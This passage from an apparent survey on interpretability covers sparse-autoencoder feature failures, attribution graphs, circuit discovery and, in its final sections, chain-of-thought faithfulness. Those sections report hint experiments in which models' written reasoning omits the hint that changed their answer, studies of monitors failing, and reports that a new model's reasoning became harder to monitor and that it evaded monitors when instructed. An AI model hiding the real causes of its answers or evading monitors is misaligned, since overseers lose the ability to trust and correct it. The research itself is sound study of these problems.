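For rare features, which fired in 0.5% to 5% of cases, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Quadrupling the autoencoder's width hardly changed sensitivity. With a larger k, more features score close to the cutoff, where a small change of wording can reorder them. The features nearest the cutoff stopped firing after 94.1% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it after 0.6%. Over the same increase in k, the widest autoencoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity fell from 1.35 to 0.89, an improvement by the usual measure.

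Tian and colleagues found the opposite for the number of active features: at a given width, average sensitivity was higher when more features were active. The two papers used different models and mostly different autoencoders, and one tested reworded texts while the other tested new texts of the same kind. Some misses after a paraphrase are correct, because a feature that detects a particular word should stop firing when the word is gone. Anyone who needs reliable features should therefore test the autoencoder they plan to use. Huang and colleagues also offer a partial fix, an addition to the training objective that raised rare features' sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points.

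### Feature absorption

One well-understood cause of misses is absorption, in which a specific feature absorbs part of a more general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that appears to fire on words starting with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short". Instead, a second feature fires on "short" and its variants, and it also carries the information that the word starts with S.

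They confirmed this by removing features while the model named the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S. But when they first took the "starts with S" component out of that feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was getting the first-letter information from the "short" feature, not from the feature that seemed to represent it.

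Absorption occurs because training rewards autoencoders for accurate reconstruction with few active features. An autoencoder can represent "short" with two features, one for the word and one for its first letter, or with a single feature that combines them, since the word always starts with S. Both reconstructions are equally accurate, but the second uses fewer features. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's feature for the general one stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

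"A is for Absorption" found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders it tested, and changing their size or sparsity didn't get rid of it. In sparser autoencoders, first-letter features tended to miss many words that began with their letter, but were usually right when they fired. Features in less sparse autoencoders caught more of those words but also fired on more words that began with other letters.

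Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something nearly the reverse, in which the general feature replaces the specific ones. Suppose a text activates k members of a family, such as several kinds of fruit. Representing each separately costs λk, where λ is the training penalty per active feature. Representing them all as "fruit" costs λ for the one feature, plus an error of α²k, where α measures how much each member differs from the family's common direction. The general feature alone is cheaper when

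λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

If α² is 0.5, the penalty has to reach 1 when two members are active, but only 0.625 when five are. Once the penalty reaches that level, the autoencoder would miss the difference between an apple and a pear. The formula compares only these two options, while real autoencoders can mix them. Still, its predictions matched simulated data, and Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in how autoencoders for a small language model represent families of words.

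Both kinds of absorption are a problem for safety audits. A "harmful requests" feature could fail to activate on requests about weapons because weapons have a feature of their own. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent from the model.

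### Features that fire on the wrong texts

A feature can also fire on text that its label doesn't describe. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that fire much more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Other researchers had taken this difference as evidence that such features represent reasoning, but a feature could instead be detecting words like "wait" and "therefore", which are unusually common in reasoning texts.

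Ma and colleagues selected 100 features for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Some of these effects were small. In the main experiments, the share of features with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%.

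They then had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed. For every feature, it found texts without reasoning that made the feature fire and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Because the search was persistent, with up to ten rounds for each feature, it shows that the label "reasoning" isn't exactly right for any of them, but not how often each would be wrong on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also point out that the model might represent reasoning across many features at once.

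The usual way of scoring a feature's description can hide such false alarms. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score because the scoring mostly rewards covering the cases where the feature fires, and hardly penalises including the many other uses of "stop" where the feature does not fire.

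Even an accurate description may not be specific to one feature. McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1% of the features shared their label with at least one other. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since features in different layers could be passing along the same information. But when a researcher reports that a model uses "the plural nouns feature", a reader can't tell which of the 101 it is.

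McCann proposes a stricter score, though without trying it on new descriptions. A judge reads a description of a feature and two texts. The feature fires on one text and a similar feature fires only on the other. A good description lets the judge pick the text on which the described feature fires. If the description were "plural nouns" and it fitted both features, the judge would do no better than chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise count a description as well supported only if it passes tests with near misses and counterexamples.

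### Features that fire but don't matter

A feature can fire on exactly the right texts and still have little effect on what the model does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which a model completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They used a statistical method to rank features by how well they predicted the answer. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. They chose this example after seeing the results, but they also prove that the problem is general. Two models can agree on all ordinary texts and still respond differently when a researcher edits a feature, because the edit can cause activity that those texts never produce. Similarly, the two income models agreed at €0 and €2,000 but not in between.

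As with attributions, it helps to estimate how the model's output responds to the change itself. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the model's answer. In four pairs of models and autoencoders, the predictions had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where the removal had any effect. Predictions based on how features and answers varied together were right in only 17% to 35% of those cases. These figures are below half probably because such predictions are often zero. For example, a method that uses only the activity at the last word predicts no change when the feature is active only on earlier words.

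### Which error costs more

Suppose that, given the evidence, a feature matters with probability p. Let M be the cost of missing it if it does, and A the cost of a false alarm if it doesn't. Flagging it is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which means

p > A / (A + M).

If missing something that matters is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, we should flag anything with more than a 5% chance of mattering. If the ratio is reversed, that threshold should rise to 95%.

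Subhash and colleagues contrast a protein scientist with a loan applicant. The scientist is usually more concerned that an explanation will miss something important, and the applicant that it will flag something that doesn't matter. The applicant needs only one change that is certain to work, so the bank's letter can safely leave out the others. An inspector looking for discrimination starts with the scientist's concern, but needs much stronger evidence before accusing the bank, because a false accusation does serious harm.

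When the event being detected is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even if specificity is high. Suppose a company uses a "harmful requests" feature to monitor a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the feature catches 90 of the harmful requests and also flags 9,999 harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if people or a slower test then check every flag. If the system automatically refuses all flagged requests, it refuses about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

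The company might try to catch the remaining ten by lowering the threshold at which it reacts to the feature. This works if the feature fires weakly on them. If absorption stops the feature from firing on them at all, lowering the threshold doesn't help, and the company has to find the more specific features that fire in its place.

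## Whether explanations of single cases reveal the whole model

An explanation can include everything that mattered in one case and still mislead someone who applies it to other cases. Most popular methods explain only one prediction at a time, which is a problem for auditors, who want to know what the model does in general.

Local explanations are popular because a complicated model can be simple near one input. A smooth curve looks almost straight close up, which is why LIME can often describe a model near one case with only a few weights. The loan model, which approves anyone with no past default and a job or savings, is also simpler near a single case. Our applicant has no past default, a job and savings. If we change at most one of these facts, the rule "approve anyone with no past default" always matches the model. It first fails after two changes, when the applicant has neither a job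 nor savings.

Other applicants need different local explanations:

| Applicant | Decision | Single changes that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, job and savings | Approve | default |
| Clean record, job only | Approve | default, job |
| Clean record, savings only | Approve | default, savings |
| Clean record, neither | Refuse | job, savings |
| Past default, with a job, savings or both | Refuse | default |
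| Past default, neither | Refuse | none |

The fifth row covers three of the eight combinations. If all eight are equally common, changing the default record alone reverses 75% of decisions, changing the job alone reverses 25%, and changing the savings alone also reverses 25%. Someone who saw only our applicant's explanation might think that jobs and savings never matter, while someone who saw only the last row might think that none of the three factors ever matters.

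### Rules that state where they apply

One remedy is to attach a range to each local explanation. Two years after LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed Anchors (2018), which explains a prediction with an if-then rule and reports two numbers about it. For a rule A that explains the model's output on the case x,

precision = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage = P( z satisfies A ),

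where z is a random input. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is above a threshold, such as 95%.

| Rule explaining our applicant's approval | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No past default | 75% | 50% |
| No past default, and a job | 100% | 25% |
| No past default, a job and savings | 100% | 12.5% |

With a threshold of 95%, Anchors would select the second rule or the equally good "no past default, and savings". Either rule shows the reader which other applicants it applies to and implies nothing about the rest.

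If we collect such rules from enough applicants, they can form a global explanation. The two approval rules, together with "refuse anyone with a past default" and "refuse anyone with no job and no savings", correctly cover all eight combinations. A large model might need thousands of rules, many covering only a few cases. A rule's precision also depends on how we draw the random inputs, so it may be wrong if those inputs don't resemble real applicants.

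### Averaging the scores

We can also try to explain the whole model by averaging the scores of many local explanations, but positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose we compute SHAP scores for all eight kinds of applicant, comparing each with the average applicant. Our applicant's clean record scores 11/24. For someone who has a job and savings but also a past default, the default scores −11/24. Every score has an opposite like this, so each feature's average is 0. The phone brand, which the model ignores, also averages 0, so the averages don't show which features the model uses.

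Averaging the absolute values of the scores solves this problem. The default record then averages 3/8, and job and savings average 1/8 each. The shares of decisions that each feature can reverse have the same 3:1:1 ratio.

But we can't tell the direction of an effect from its size alone. Suppose another bank's model adds 20 points to a homeowner's credit score for choosing a long loan and subtracts 20 points from a tenant's. If half the applicants are homeowners, the average effect is 0 and the average size is 20, and we can't tell from either number that the effect depends on owning a home. An average can also make a rare effect look trivial. If the phone's brand determined the outcome of one application in a hundred, its average effect would be tiny, but an auditor would want to see those applications.

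Cancellation can also hide effects within a single explanation. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces the internal features of an image-generating network, where one feature can act at many positions in the picture. It searches for causes before adding up a feature's effects over all positions, because adding them up first would hide any feature whose effects cancel.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

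A global surrogate imitates the model on all inputs at once, so it does not require averaging local scores. But its faithfulness is still measured as an average, and it can be more faithful for some groups of people than for others.

Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants are established workers and 10% are students. Among the workers, 2% have a clean record but neither a job nor savings, and among the students 30% do. The surrogate "approve anyone with no past default" is wrong only about these people, because it approves them and the model refuses them. It therefore agrees with the model for 98% of workers and 70% of students, or 95.2% of applicants overall. The fidelity gap, measured as overall agreement minus agreement for the worst-served group, is 25.2 percentage points. A student who relied on the surrogate could expect approval and be refused.

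Subhash and colleagues call the absence of such gaps homogeneity, and point out that it becomes a matter of fairness when the groups differ by a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex. A small gap isn't enough to make an explanation good, because the explanation could be equally wrong for every group.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan and colleagues measured whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people. They tested four explanation methods on two kinds of opaque model, using data from finance, health care, college admissions and the American justice system. They found significant differences between groups. Training the explanations with methods designed to protect the worst-served group helped in some settings but not all.

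Explanations of language models can be just as uneven. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested circuits for questions about which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

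Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are local explanations of a language model's internal mechanism. Each graph traces how the model produced one token (a word or part of a word) in response to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a replacement for the MLP layers called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the MLP layers compute, and each of its features can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer.

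The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence.

Researchers can make the transcoder-based copy of a model match the original exactly on a single prompt. At every layer, they add whatever the transcoder got wrong as an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze attention by recording where the original model attended on this prompt and reusing that pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the match is exact because the error nodes absorb everything the transcoders miss, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

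Freezing attention makes the effects add up. The contribution of a feature s to a later feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. The total input to t is the sum of these contributions, and t becomes active if the total is high enough. In the graph, the features, error nodes and words are nodes, and the contributions are the connections between them.

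Two scores measure how much of a graph people could interpret. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to answer that passes only through features, not error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on important nodes. Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from features, those features get 80% of theirs from earlier features, and those get 80% from the words of the prompt, with error nodes supplying the rest at each step. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because it excludes any path that contains an error node.

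One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, built with cross-layer features, has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With transcoders that each feed only one layer, the scores for the same prompt are 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer features shorten the paths, so there are fewer steps at which an error can enter. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved the replacement score by another 0.04, averaged over 100 prompts, by letting all layers share one budget of active features.

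Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers remove the weakest. In a graph for one prompt about an acronym, cutting the nodes from 236 to 55 lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Brevity and faithfulness therefore still conflict even when the explanation covers a single word.

### From Austin to Sacramento

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

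The graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was a shortcut that skipped Texas.

To test the first route, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. They had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects, so they couldn't fit the labels to the result.

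If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap shouldn't have produced Sacramento. The experiment is good evidence that the model can use a state to find a capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the memorised link.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanism.

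One reason is that freezing attention hides why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where 1945 is option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. On another prompt, a request for malicious software in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

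### Whose mechanism is it?

A more basic objection is that the graph describes the replacement model, not the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

The Sacramento test partly answers this objection because the original model gave the new answer. If the graph had described the original model incorrectly, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. But the features the researchers altered still came from the transcoder, so the paper concludes that the test reduces the problem without removing it.

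Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by removing features from the original model and comparing the effects on other features with the influences shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

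They also describe a case where the replacement may oversimplify the original model. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders that feed one layer each showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these steps, which hid the reinforcement. If the original model also reinforces these features over several layers, the simpler graph is easier to read but less faithful.

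Researchers can compare the graphs with methods that don't need a replacement model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas sentence directly through the attention layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They describe how the model recognises Dallas as a city, and how an attention head attends to Dallas for geographic associations and carries "Austin" to the end of the sentence. They don't mention a separate Texas step.

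Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did find such a step in the same model, using transcoders, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. In 97 of 100 such questions, their graphs contained a recognisable group of features for the intermediate state or country, and suppressing the group made the right answer less likely. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Texas step could happen inside an MLP layer, and Franco and colleagues' method doesn't trace what causes an MLP layer's output.

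### Why the whole network is harder to read

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the direct connection between two transcoder features has the same strength on every input, and only the features' activity varies. If we could read the connections between all the features, a single map of their strengths would apply to every prompt, and we might not need a new graph for each one.

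The map is hard to read because millions of features send their output through a shared channel. Nearly every pair is therefore connected, even pairs that never fire together. Connections between those pairs make no difference to the model, and Ameisen and colleagues call them interference. Interference is less of a problem on a single prompt, where only a hundred or so features are active at each token. The map also leaves out connections that run through attention, because their strength changes from prompt to prompt.

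One remedy is to give more weight to connections between features that often fire together. If V is the strength of the connection from feature i to feature j, and aᵢ and aⱼ are their activities, Ameisen and colleagues compute

V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is the average over a large body of text. The result is 0 if the features never fire together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

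But the formula also removes connections through which one feature prevents another from firing. In the loan model, a past default always prevents approval, so "past default" and "approve" never fire together, and the formula would give the most important connection a score of 0. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the results depend on which texts the researcher uses to measure how often features fire together.

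Limiting the map to one task works better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and mapped only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections in this smaller map made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. The map is global for addition, but it doesn't explain anything else the model does.

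### Joining the graphs of many prompts

Researchers can also start from many local explanations and look for what they share. The usual way to find a circuit is to average the importance of each connection over many examples of a task. This assumes the model handles all the examples the same way.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this assumption by mixing two tasks, addition and the questions about boxes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. It was mostly a combination of the two earlier circuits, but a researcher who saw only its high scores might think it was one mechanism.

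Versions of a single task can differ in the same way. Of 136 pairs of variants, such as two-person and three-person versions of the Mary-and-John sentence, only 43 had circuits that both worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did.

The paper's remedy is to sort the examples by which connections matter in each, then find a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant, sorting largely separated the two variants. In four of those pairs, the new circuits also clearly divided the variants between them, compared with only two when the examples were grouped at random. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than chance.

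Franco and colleagues group whole circuits into clusters and summarise each cluster by its most typical circuit. In GPT-2 small, circuits for the Mary-and-John task form two clusters, depending on whether Mary's name comes first or second. When it comes second, the model marks it with a signal that an automatic labeller described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the model uses vaguer cues from the sentence's structure. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits form more clusters, which depend on the wording instead. The labels are less reliable in the larger Gemma 2 2B, where 31% of the signals passed a statistical test of interpretability, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

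*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines features instead of circuits. It pools each feature's scores over several phrasings of one fact and discards any feature that changes in opposite directions in different phrasings. This prevents opposite effects from cancelling out, but also removes features whose role depends on the wording.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that respond to the same words and promote the same answers across many prompts, and uses a language model to describe each group. On questions about state capitals, the paper tested how well another model could predict a group's behaviour from its description. For the words a group responds to, the average correlation was 0.77 with automatic descriptions and 0.78 with human ones. For the answers it promotes, the average was 0.81 with automatic descriptions and 0.65 with human ones. The automatic descriptions were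 therefore about as good as human ones on this task, but other researchers had already worked out the mechanism, and Arora and colleagues still chose the number of groups by hand.

Patel and colleagues searched more widely. They labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model pick the ten most promising, and judged two of those interesting. In one, the model was about to name a river's "North Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours, while their program costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph, which makes it affordable to look for recurring mechanisms. However, they labelled each graph separately and didn't combine the graphs into a general account. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew.

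*Transformer Connectomics* (2026) starts instead with a map of which attention heads in a model tend to be active together. In GPT-2 small, this map partly recovered the groups of heads in the known Mary-and-John circuit, even though it was built without using that task. Researchers can use such a map to decide where to look, but they still have to test whether the heads it groups together cause the behaviour.

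Li and Subramani (2026) found a more general obstacle in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which is that circuits for different examples of the same task can share few neurons. They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, covering six tasks and five models, and measured how much of each circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

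The larger parts recur because the model uses them for many tasks. With one standard method, removing the circuit for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but hardly any of their neurons recurred from one example to the next. An explanation built from large parts therefore applies to most cases but reveals little about any particular task. Using neurons reveals more, but the explanation has to change with almost every example.

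## Whether explanations in words report what the model computes

Explanations in words are easier to read than a circuit of neurons, and a language model will write one on request. Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans and asks it why it refused an applicant. The model replies, "because the applicant has neither a job nor savings". That reply looks equally sensible whether or not the lack of a job and savings affected the decision, while a heat map that highlights the corner of a photograph at least looks odd. Text therefore sharpens the dispute between those who put faithfulness first and those who put users first, because it is the form people find easiest to use and the one in which a false account is hardest to notice.

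A language model's self-explanation comes after its answer, so it can't have influenced that answer. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, comes before the answer, and the model uses it as input when generating the text that follows. The reasoning can therefore be part of the computation, much as a person may need paper to do long division.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A model produces them in the same way as any other text, without access to a record of how it reached its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Deleting words and watching the output is also a poor test for language models, because a model may still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers delete every word that expresses it, and removing a comma can change its answer.

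There is more reason to expect written reasoning to be faithful, but Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can fail. The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons for it, which researchers test by planting a hint. It may need the extra computing steps that writing provides, even though the words don't describe them, which researchers test by damaging the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse. Or it may encode information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text should make its answers worse. When Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, the answer often stayed the same, though this varied widely between tasks.

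### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the hint test. They added a hint to the prompt, such as an expert's opinion, that pushed models towards a particular answer. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. The test works because the researchers added the hint themselves, so they know one cause of the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

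In March 2026, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords such as "professor". These are the results for five of the models:

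| Model | Reasoning relies on the hint, according to the judge | Reasoning contains a keyword | Final answer contains a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Reasoning can mention a hint without giving it as the reason for the answer. This probably explains why Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning contained a keyword almost every time, but the judge found that it relied on the hint only about two-thirds of the time. A user who sees only the final answer may learn even less. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning usually mentioned the hint, but its final answers never did.

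The rates also depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young's alternative method, which accepted any reasoning that contained a keyword and asked three other models about the rest, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the two methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. We therefore can't conclude that DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful, although its rate rose from 39% in the 2025 study to 74.8% in this one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed.

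The kind of hint matters too. The judge found that the reasoning relied on the hint in 79.4% of cases when the hint came from a stolen answer key, but in 35.5% when the hint falsely said that the model had chosen that answer before. Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young reviews, found a larger gap on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

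Some of the apparent omissions may be due to chance, because language models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. The hint about an earlier answer changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. If 9% of the answers would have changed anyway, and a third of those landed on the hinted option, chance would account for about 180 of the 650. In those cases, an explanation that left out the hint would be accurate. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking each question several times without a hint.

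If a hint changed a model's answer but the model's explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation left out a cause. Passing this hint test shows less than failing it, because an explanation can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else.

### Mentioning the cause and helping a monitor

A company can watch an AI system for misbehaviour without a complete account of how the system works, as long as it has text with warning signs in it and a monitor, usually another AI model, that notices them. Researchers call this property monitorability.

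*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. The faithfulness score depends on how much a model's reasoning about one input helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar input. For monitorability, the researchers make a change that affects the answer, and a monitor has to detect that change's influence from the reasoning alone. The monitor's score is its sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.

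Suppose someone adds the note "a senior officer recommends refusal" to a loan file, and the model refuses the loan. If its reasoning is "The officer's note says refuse, so I refuse", a monitor can easily detect the note's influence but can't use this text to predict how the model treats savings when there is no note. A long and accurate account of how the model weighs jobs, savings and defaults would allow good predictions about most applicants, but if it left out the note, it wouldn't help the monitor detect the note's influence.

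Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for either property doesn't establish the other. In one study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in 59 pieces of code. The researchers blocked a direction in the model's internal activity associated with written reasoning that identified a flaw. This changed 15 of the 59 verdicts, while blocking random directions changed 5 to 11.

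They then had three OpenAI models judge whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judges could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but their majority verdict matched the human label only 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The study's evidence for faithfulness is weak, since one random direction changed almost as many verdicts as the chosen one. It is more convincing as evidence that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information.

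In a small set of cases in their other study, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so reading the reasoning may not have helped the monitor. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning than when it sees only the system's actions.

Written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring some of the newest models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. One likely reason is that Astra can do many more tasks without needing to write any reasoning. Google DeepMind also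 describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remains legible.

OpenAI says its findings about Astra's ability to evade monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, so the findings don't show how often Astra would do so without being told to. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI and Anthropic publish some tests of faithfulness, but that no leading developer reports a set of tests covering all three kinds of failure.

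### Faithful text and human-sounding text

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) measured both the faithfulness and the plausibility of the same explanations. The classifiers it studied take an image and a text as input, such as a photograph and a question about it. These classifiers don't produce text, so the researchers trained GPT-2 to generate an explanation from a classifier's internal activity.

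The simplest version of this explainer learned only to imitate reference explanations. A second version also learned to write text from which another network could recover the classifier's answer. For the full method, CAuSE, the researchers also copied some of the internal activity from one input into the processing of another, both in the classifier and in a twin classifier that works from the explanation. They then trained the explainer and the twin so that the twin's altered answers matched the classifier's.

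The faithfulness test changes the classifier's internal activity until its answer changes, then checks whether the explainer's answer changes in the same way. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is lower if the explainer often fails to produce usable text. Plausibility is the overlap between the explanation's words and those of the reference explanation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each table cell gives faithfulness, then plausibility.

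| Classifier and task | Imitation only | Imitation and matching answers | CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT, questions about images | 11.4 / 0.57 | 9.9 / 0.33 | 40.2 / 0.33 |
| FLAVA, questions about images | 41.5 / 0.55 | 29.0 / 0.48 | 44.9 / 0.13 |
| CLIP+MFB, hateful memes | 18.2 / 0.70 | 10.5 / 0.67 | 52.7 / 0.70 |
| Qwen-VL, hateful memes | 55.4 / 0.58 | 65.6 / 0.68 | 66.0 / 0.55 |

CAuSE was more faithful than imitation in all 12 combinations of classifier and task, and less plausible in 11. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that faithfulness and plausibility trade off. But the size of the loss in plausibility was largely unrelated to the size of the gain in faithfulness. With CLIP+MFB on memes, faithfulness nearly tripled and plausibility stayed the same. With FLAVA on questions about images, faithfulness rose by only 3 points and plausibility fell by three-quarters. The middle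 version did worse than imitation on both measures in seven of the 12 combinations and better on both in one.

The trade-off also depends on what counts as plausible. People wrote the reference explanations for two of the three tasks. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the third, which used memes, and the researchers checked them. If a classifier doesn't reason as people do, a faithful explanation of it has to differ from the reference. For example, one classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. The imitating explainer wrote about the sky and the clouds, as a person might. CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white", which scores badly for plausibility but might reveal that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

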